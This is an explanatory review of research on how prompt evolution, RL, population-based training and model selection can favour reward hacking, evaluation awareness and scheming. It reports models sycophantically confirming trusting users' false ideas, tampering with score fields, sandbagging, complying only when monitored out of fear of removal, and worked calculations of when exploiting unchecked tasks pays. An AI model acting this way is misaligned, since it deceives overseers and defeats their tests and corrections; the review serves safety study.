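
GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, evolves the prompts given to a language model. It runs the model with one prompt on a small batch of tasks, then shows the transcripts and scores to a language model that writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the batch, it joins the pool of candidates. GEPA chooses which prompts to revise from those that do best on at least one task, so that it does not discard a useful idea just because the prompt's average score is low.

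This selection rule can also preserve a narrow exploit. Suppose one prompt scores 0.7 on every task without exploits, while another scores 1.0 on a tenth of the tasks through an exploit and 0.6 on the rest. The second prompt averages only 0.64, but it stays eligible as a parent because it has the highest score on some tasks. A later revision could combine its exploit with better instructions for the other tasks.

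Researchers compared GEPA with RL in three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards. In the simplest, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and following the hint earned a higher reward. In another, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and stored memories showed whether they tended to trust AI advice. Agreeing with the trusting users earned a higher reward. In the last, a model built chains of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised its own work. A language model read the criticism before grading the result, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

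The researchers looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the written reasoning of the RL-trained models. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it. In all three environments, RL-trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. One evolved prompt told the model to classify users as sceptics or believers, debunk the sceptics' ideas and confirm the believers' ideas. The RL-trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe what they told the user, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

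A readable exploit in an evolved prompt is also easier to remove than one learned through RL, which leaves no corresponding passage to delete. When a language model deleted the exploitative instructions from the evolved prompts, hacking fell and true performance generally improved. Some prompts retained indirect traces of the exploit that still caused a little hacking.

### Limits of the prompt comparison

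GEPA's prompts earned less reward than RL in two of the three environments. Showing GEPA examples of an RL-trained model's answers narrowed the gap. One possible reason for the gap is that some strategies are hard to put into words. Another is that GEPA makes a few large changes where RL makes many small ones. If the strongest exploits are the hardest to describe, a prompt search may look more transparent partly because it doesn't find them.

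The researchers also chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing. This is a fair test of whether prompts reveal exploits that written reasoning omits, but the difference between the two might be smaller on long coding tasks, where a model often has to plan its exploit. The comparison used models with similar hacking rates, so it could show a difference in how visible the hacking was, but not in how often each method leads to it.

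GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them in ordinary English. Evolution alone does not make prompts readable. Other search methods, such as gradient-guided search, can produce strings of apparently random tokens that still change a model's behaviour. GEPA's prompts could also become less clear if the model that writes them were trained to maximise the prompts' scores.

An evolved prompt also need not mention hacking that the model already does without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the requested self-criticism before any optimisation, so GEPA's prompts did not need an instruction to omit it. The researchers had to strengthen the request before they could test whether the search would introduce the exploit. The same problem applies to evolved programs that call a language model, because the program's code does not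 show what the model tends to do.

The evidence so far suggests that searching over prompts instead of parameters makes gaming more visible, at least when a language model writes the prompts and the exploit is new. The evidence does not show that gaming becomes less common. Searches over code often game their tests, and the kernel cases show that readable exploits can go unnoticed until someone outside the project checks them.

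## Selection over whole training runs

The searches compared so far select among answers, parameter settings, programs or prompts. Developers also select among whole training runs, for example by starting several and continuing only the best. This adds an outer loop, a slower selection process that acts on the results of a faster one. The outer loop can favour behaviour that the faster process would never reinforce, even if both use the same score.

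Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this by adding an outer loop to simple learners without changing the score. The learners' outputs affected their own later inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or it can exploit the score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

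Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A recommender that learns from one click at a time has an incentive to drive users away, but the incentive is not revealed because no update credits a recommendation with its effect on later users.

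### Population-based training

The outer loop in these experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Several networks train in parallel, usually by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. After a fixed interval, the method replaces the parameters and settings of each network in the worst-scoring 20% with those of a network from the best 20%. It then perturbs the copied settings, typically multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

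The copying step needs only a score, so it can select for something the training loss doesn't measure. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks on the usual loss but selected them by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Selection raised BLEU on a separate test set from 22.30 to 22.65. When a network found a good strategy by chance, copying soon spread it throughout the population, and an exploit would spread in the same way.

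The outer loop also has a limited time horizon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes standard population based training as greedy because it selects for the best score at the next comparison, which can reduce performance later in training.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues' main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and receives this reward:

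| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers wanted the learner to care only about the present reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour here. Cooperation stands for any action that improves the learner's future situation but lowers its present score.

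Krueger and colleagues gave each learner a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. They trained it with REINFORCE to maximize only the present reward, and it learned to defect. When they added population-based training, which selected learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, many populations learned to cooperate, even though the reward table was the same.

Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. In a large population, some learners happen to cooperate unusually often, and copying spreads their behaviour. Short intervals leave the gradient less time to push the copies back towards defection.

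A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each at any single step was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation from the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and reduces the next step's error by σ², the variance it removes, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, while large populations trained with an outer loop often did.

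### Why the outer loop favours cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time span, so the later benefits of cooperation count. To isolate it, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over T steps. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, which a longer time span cannot explain. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action. Let q be the probability that a learner cooperates now, and q₀ the probability that it cooperated at the previous step. Its expected reward is

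q₀ − q/2 − 1/2.

Gradient descent treats q₀ as fixed, so it lowers q. The outer loop compares different learners. If their policies change slowly, each learner's q₀ is close to its q, and the expected reward becomes (q − 1)/2, which rises with q. Selection on single-step reward therefore favours cooperators, because learners that cooperate now probably also cooperated before.

A worked example in the paper has five learners that always cooperate, with a round of copying after every step. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, and a copy of it replaces another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the previous action in its environment was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later both earn −1/2 while the remaining cooperators earn 0, so copies of the cooperators replace the defectors within a few rounds. Krueger and colleagues incorrectly write that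 the copy replaces the original and the cycle repeats.

Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation mechanism without an outer loop by using Q-learning, which estimates each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Their learner counted only the present reward and averaged over all past experience. In three of five runs, it failed by cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed in this way.

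The learner can keep switching between cooperation and defection. When its estimate for defection is higher, it defects and earns 1/2 once, then mostly −1/2, until that estimate falls below the one for cooperation and it switches back. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps when the learner started with an invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting and an initial state in which it had just cooperated. Without this unusual start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

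### Rotating learners between environments

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which moves each learner to another learner's environment after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the next learner in that environment. Cooperation therefore raises a competitor's score, so the outer loop no longer selects for it.

With context swapping, learners cooperated about as often as they did without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with copying after every step, where they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the failures in Q-learning.

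It did not help in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched the recommendations became more likely to return. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using 20 recommenders in each and selecting on accuracy. They kept the settings fixed, so copying parameters was the only difference.

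With copying, accuracy rose faster, and so did the shift in which users visited and what interested them. Users' interests also changed more overall. At equal accuracy, copying produced a larger shift than the other method above 60% accuracy and a smaller one below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly good predictors can pick up the incentive. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of selection, because the shift accumulates over time and runs with equal accuracy may have trained for different lengths of time.

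The results also depended on the simulated users: they held when user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift when copying was used. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the user populations diverge, so a recommender that suits one population may not suit another.

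The prisoner's dilemma experiment is among the cleanest evidence that a search process can change behaviour without changing the score. However, its learners have only one parameter, and its designers built in an exploit that is easy to learn, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in large models.

### Shortening the time span

If a longer time span reveals an exploit, shortening it may hide one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL credits an action at step i with its own reward and all later ones:

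rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

MONA credits it with

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing the actual outcome. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The second depended mainly on the share of tests the code passed. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 1.0 in the first step, and the code might then pass 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL would credit the trivial tests with 2.0 and the thorough ones with 1.6. MONA would credit both with 1.0, so the trivial tests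 would gain no advantage.

The results matched this reasoning. Across ten runs per method, models trained with ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests, which earned them a higher measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The rewards were the same for both methods, and models trained with each tried the exploit during training, but only those trained with ordinary RL learned it. The starting model was artificial in that its prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

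MONA prevents only exploits that need several steps. In the same environment, a model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have learned Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

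The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. An exploit returned in another of Farquhar and colleagues' environments when they calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval with a learned classifier in a grid game where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original reference data, 91.5% of episodes under ordinary RL used this exploit and none did under MONA. With Heath's best classifier, the agent also never used the exploit, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so insufficient training may explain the low success rate.

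An outer loop that selects among training runs could undo MONA's protection. If a developer trained twenty models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, a model that happened to write trivial tests would again be more likely to be kept. Krueger and colleagues' results make this a reasonable concern, though neither group tested MONA with an outer loop.

### Retraining until a model passes

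Developers often select models by hand, much as population-based training does automatically. They save checkpoints, copies of a model from different points in training, and keep the one that does best on a test. They also tune settings or retrain when the results are disappointing. These choices favor models that do well on the test, even if no gradient is calculated from it.

Selection of this kind may still be much safer than training on the test. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one with another method, until one passes. The probability that this model is aligned is

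(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

About 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six attempts on average. If the developer instead adds to the loss a penalty for failing the test, gradient descent may find a small change that makes a misaligned model pass. The essay's guess is that the chance of alignment would then stay near 10%.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but a commenter objected that they probably are not. In the extreme case, either all the methods work (a 10% chance) or none do (90%). A pass on the first attempt still implies a 50% chance of alignment. But a developer who retries without limit will eventually get a pass, and only 10% of those passes will come from aligned models. The number of failed attempts is therefore important evidence that developers should report with the result.

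The test also has to be informative. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so training and validation signals are not two separate kinds.

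### How strong selection is with few candidates

Release choices can inflate a model's score on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's own tests, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them.

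The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score, on average, about 22 points above the true level they share. This gain comes from noise and doesn't change how the released model behaves.

When candidates differ, their number limits how far selection can change behaviour. The selected candidate can have a trait only if at least one candidate has it, and the chance of that follows the same formula as the chance of finding an exploit in n tries. The table shows this limit for a trait that each candidate has with an independent probability of 1%. The middle column assumes normally distributed scores.

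| Candidates | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Highest possible chance that it has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 63% |

These limits apply only if the trait guarantees the top score. If its correlation with the score is 0.3, choosing the best of ten raises the trait by about 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations. Choosing once among a few candidates is therefore a weaker form of selection than RL, which can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one.

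Repeated selection can be much stronger than a single choice. If every new set of ten candidates descends from the previous winner and inherits its traits, three rounds can make a rare trait up to a thousand times as common. Under population-based training, a trait that always puts a network in the top 20% doubles its share each round while it is rare. It would grow from one network in a thousand to a majority in ten rounds.

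### Fitness-seeking

An AI system that understood these selection processes might aim to do well in them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a system a fitness-seeker. It ultimately aims to keep its influence on the model's behaviour through deployment, or to get something that leads closely to that, such as reward. The essay's general principle is that selection favours internal patterns that cause behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker, but reward no longer fully determines which patterns survive once developers also choose models by separate tests.

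Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares models that seek reward over a whole episode, models that seek the credit given to a single action, and models that seek to be deployed. They can behave alike in training, but different tests would reveal them. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should accept, even if the developers then discard it, while a model that seeks to be deployed should refuse.

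Discarding models that accept therefore favours those that want to be deployed, along with well-behaved ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that repeated selection against visible misbehaviour pushes towards motives that are harder to detect, though it describes its analysis as speculative. A later essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the underlying model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives.

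The size of this effect depends on whether developers only filter models or also retrain them. Suppose 59% of candidates are reward-seekers, 1% are deployment-seekers and 40% are neither. If their pass rates are 10%, 100% and 90% respectively, about 43% of candidates pass. Among those that pass, the share of deployment-seekers rises from 1% to 2.3% and the share of reward-seekers falls from 59% to 14%. A single filter can multiply a trait's share by at most one divided by the overall pass rate.

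Retraining has no such limit, because it can create motives that none of the candidates had. If developers trained all the failing models until they passed, and one in ten of the failing reward-seekers came to want deployment instead, the share of models that want to be deployed would rise to about 6%. Most of the remaining reward-seekers would also pass.

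## How systems come to tell tests from real use

A model can only pass its tests and then behave differently in use if some cue distinguishes the two situations and the model can act on it. For selection to build up this behaviour, some action must also lower the score in the test but bring an advantage outside it. If there is selection pressure only in the test, a system may still behave differently in use, but only because it started with that tendency or the search happened to reach it.

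### The organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria created all these conditions by accident. He was studying how self-copying programs evolve under high mutation rates, the line of research that produced "survival of the flattest". Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study robustness to mutation separately from this benefit, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made a program replicate faster.

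Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the others in the population. This should have stopped replication rates from improving. They stayed constant at first, but later began to rise again.

Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. A mutant that didn't replicate in the test was no faster there than its parent, so it passed, returned to the population and replicated quickly.

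Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicated faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This measured organisms in their normal environment, so there was no separate test for them to recognise or pass by luck.

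This is one researcher's anecdote, without measurements, but it is more informative than most because he tried successive fixes. When he removed the cue, the systems stopped recognizing the test but kept gaming it. The gaming stopped only when he removed the difference between test and use.

### A small model of the two pressures

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why performing the tasks at random could pay. Suppose an organism can't tell the test from real use and performs the helpful tasks with probability p in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and then grows at the rate 1 + pb, where b is the extra growth from always performing the tasks. Its expected growth is

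W = (1 − p)(1 + pb) = 1 + (b − 1)p − bp².

The slope, b − 1 − 2bp, is zero at

p = (b − 1)/(2b).

For b = 3 the best p is 1/3, which gives an expected growth of 1.33. An organism that never performs the tasks grows at 1, and one that always performs them never survives the test. If b is 1 or less, the benefit does not make up for the risk of deletion, and the best p is 0.

A cue helps an organism much more than randomness does. With b = 3, an organism that recognises the test perfectly always passes and then grows at 4. Even a cue that is right only 60% of the time in both situations helps. An organism that performs the tasks only when this cue points to real use passes with probability 0.6 and then grows at 2.8, for an expected growth of 1.68. Selection can therefore favour a weak ability to detect the test and then improve it step by step.

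The frequency of testing also matters. If an organism must pass n independent tests and then grows for k rounds before it faces any more, the best p is

p = (kb − n)/(b(k + n)),

or 0 if kb is no greater than n. With b = 3 and one round of growth, three tests instead of one reduce the best p from 1/3 to 0. With one test and five rounds of growth, it rises to 0.78. Ofria's system tested organisms only when they mutated, so a mutant that got through once could have many unmutated descendants that never faced the test.

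### When training scores only the test

In ordinary training, only behaviour in scored episodes affects the score, so a model that behaves well only when tested gets the same score as one that always behaves well. Which of the two training produces therefore depends on the starting model and on the implicit bias of the search. Because the model uses the same parameters in tests and in real use, training it to behave well in tests will often improve its behaviour in real use too, unless it already treats the two situations differently.

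Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, studied such a tie. They first trained the language model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as a means to an end and to know how oversight works. They never showed it examples of behaving differently when unwatched. They then trained it with RL in three simulated workplaces where a company rule conflicted with the user's interests. In one of them, the rule, from a sales playbook, was to recommend a paid plan to users who needed only the free one.

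A file in each workplace showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always complied would earn the same reward as one that complied only when monitored. The table shows how much more often the model followed the rule when monitored than when unmonitored, averaged over four runs after RL.

| Rule | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|
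| Sell the paid plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points |

A control model, which had learned about tools and oversight but not the other traits, went through the same RL. After training, its behaviour did not depend on monitoring in two of the workplaces. In the third, it depended partly on monitoring, though the model's reasoning was about following the policy, not oversight. The same search and reward therefore led to different behaviour from different starting models.

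The reward did not distinguish between the two policies, but it could still amplify one of them. Before RL, the model followed the sales playbook in about 10% of monitored episodes. In 71% of those, its reasoning was that breaking the rule might get it taken out of service, which would leave future users without help. RL reinforced this reasoning along with the compliant answer, which is the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. The reasoning supports compliance only when someone is watching.

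Mitrani Hadida and colleagues designed the experiment to make this outcome likely. They worded the tasks to elicit as much of this reasoning as possible, and the three workplaces are variations on the same conflict. The control received much less training before RL, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference. RL lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have produced unconditional compliance. The result reproduced fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models.

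A developer could break the tie by also scoring episodes in which the file reports no monitoring. If these made up a tenth of the training episodes, a model that complied only when watched would lose reward in that tenth. Like Ofria's final fix, this would also measure the system in the situation where it had been free to behave differently.

### When RL rewards telling the two apart

RL restores the opposite pressures when one part of the reward pays for capability and another penalises visible misbehaviour. Suppose an exploit adds 0.2 to the reward on the 80% of tasks where nothing checks for it, and costs 1 on the 20% where something does. Compared with honest work, always using the exploit changes the average reward by

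0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04,

while using it only on unchecked tasks adds 0.16. RL now has a reason to prefer the conditional policy over both of the others. The cue need not be reliable, because acting on it beats honest work as long as it is right more than about 56% of the time on both types of task.

Without a cue, the model would earn the most reward by never using the exploit. Ofria's organisms benefited from acting at random because their success was the product of survival and growth, and that product is highest at an intermediate p. In this example, average reward changes linearly with the rate of exploitation, so no intermediate rate can beat both extremes.

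The two pressures can also come from different stages of training. A developer may first reward a model for passing flawed coding tests and later penalise it for cheating on tasks designed to catch cheats. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a slower process in which developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and then improve their models on those tests. If a model misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is monitoring it, this process may keep selecting for models that judge this correctly.

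Experiments show that RL can teach language models to behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four "vulnerability games", training environments that each contain a deliberate loophole nobody told the models to exploit. In one game, models learned to appear safe only in such situations. In the others, they learned to overstate how often their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to tamper with a score field they could access. Task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as an exploit became more common, so a developer who monitored only performance would have missed it.

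In the study, student models also picked up exploits through supervised training on the answers of a capable model that had learned them. In several cases, however, exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through RL. This suggests that the search process can affect how hard the same exploit is to remove. Because the researchers built the loopholes in, the results can't show how often ordinary training environments reward models for telling tests from real use.

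### Test awareness before and after RL

Researchers measure models' awareness of tests in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes prompted awareness, which is how well a model can identify tests when asked, from unprompted awareness, which appears in transcripts without anyone asking. A model may be very good at recognising tests when asked but seldom mention them otherwise.

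The most detailed record of unprompted awareness of testing during RL comes from OpenAI's model o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of its capability training, which took place before any safety training. The share of samples in which the model stated that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. This share stayed at zero in capability tests.

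A broader habit called metagaming increased in both types of test. Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model asked to fix software might speculate about hidden tests that will run after it submits its answer. In one alignment test, about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase there.

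Greater awareness did not make the model behave better in these tests. In one, the model fills in a private survey and must then give a safety board a copy of its answers. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during RL but showed no significant net change. We would expect this from the opposite-pressures argument, because capability training rewarded the model for attending to graders, while nothing yet penalised misaligned behaviour.

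The effects of alignment training then varied widely between tests. Between the end of capability RL and the released model, metagaming on an impossible coding task barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

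The large drop in log falsification is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these two explanations apart when it published the results in March 2026.

Open models allow a comparison across more stages of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave questions from an honesty benchmark to Olmo 3 models saved after each stage. A second language model rated the answers for signs of test awareness. The final Think models are the only ones in the table trained with RL.

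| Stage of training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The largest relative increase came with supervised fine-tuning in both models, and only the larger model's rate rose much after that. Nearly all the later signs were weak or ambiguous. Answers with explicit or strategic awareness were slightly more common in the base models (0.3% and 0.5%) than in the Think models (0.2% and 0.1%), though each figure represents only a few answers.

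Olmo therefore shows nothing like o3's tenfold rise. The amount of RL may explain the difference, but the tests also differed. The Olmo models answered benchmark questions, whereas o3 faced scenarios where it could deceive or cheat.

### What models already know from text

Ofria's organisms had to evolve from scratch the ability to recognise their test, whereas a language model has already read about benchmarks, graders and monitoring before RL begins. Heidari and colleagues looked for this knowledge in models' internal activations, using 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt indicated that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, which they then used to separate real user chats from benchmark questions.

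In all six models studied, the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The Olmo base models already made the distinction. Supervised fine-tuning sharpened it and changed its direction, but the direction stayed almost the same through DPO and RL. This suggests that RL adds little to the basic ability to tell tests from ordinary use. However, benchmark questions also differ from chats in style and subject, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences. The measurement was also almost unrelated to whether a model showed awareness of being tested in its answer to a particular question.

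Some cues are easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests, but mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A model with this accuracy that used an exploit only when it judged a conversation to be real would almost never use it in a test, and would miss only about one real opportunity in twenty.

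A model can have this ability without using it. GPT-5.2 said without prompting that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, far less often than it recognised tests when asked. In real conversations the rate was 0.018%.

One of the o3 experiments helps distinguish what RL adds from what the model had already learned from text. The prompts for both versions of a question-answering test included a statement that the model was being tested. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during RL only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. The model could draw on general knowledge about tests in both versions, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference. More likely, RL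 made the model better at noticing when such knowledge might be useful.

In a LessWrong discussion of *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one of the researchers suggests an informal rule for predicting when a model will think about feedback or oversight. The rule is to imagine a model trained only on capability tasks rewarded by outcome, and ask when such thinking would have been useful to it. This would explain why awareness spread to alignment tests that were never part of the training, but it is a guess about the mechanism.

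Knowledge from text may affect a model's behaviour even if the model never mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that knowledge about evaluations from training may make models behave more safely without saying they are being evaluated. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing statements of awareness in a model's reasoning has at most small effects on its answers. Counting such statements can therefore miss the influence of training on text.

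### Removing the cues

Williams and colleagues removed most of the cues by building tests from real conversations. They kept each conversation up to a certain user message and had a new model write the next reply. On all three measures, including metagaming, GPT-5.2's awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

This resembles Ofria's second step, matching the test inputs to those in the population, and has a similar limitation. A model that misbehaves rarely and unpredictably can still pass. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

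Making a test environment more realistic can't remove every cue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task itself. Many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. For a model with information about how developers usually deploy it, such a task could itself be reasonable evidence of a test.

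### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model that knows it is being tested still needs some idea of what the test rewards to game it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six succeeded less often in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

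A language model may recognise a test and still do worse because it has misjudged the objective. It faces many tests with different objectives, and a response that passes one may fail another. Ofria's organisms did not have this difficulty, because they faced a single test that the same response always passed.

Measurements show that Anthropic's recent models are more aware of being tested, but the effect of this awareness on their behaviour is less clear. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a later measurement that also uses a model's internal activations. This measurement linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts,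 compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A model can also get better at recognizing tests while saying so less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model said it was aware in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who relied on these statements would have concluded that awareness was declining.

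A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 provides clearer evidence that awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

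On most other tasks of this type, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded high scores while penalising cheating in recognisable traps. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and the before-and-after comparison used only one environment. Testing copies of the model saved at different points in training, with and without the added sentence, would show whether this sensitivity was present before RL or grew during it.

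## Arguments about models that game training deliberately

Two models can earn the same reward for different reasons. One may aim to do what its developers want, while another may have an unrelated aim and behave well in training so that it can pursue that aim later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it games its training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. The term excludes a model whose aim is simply reward, even though that model also games its training deliberately.

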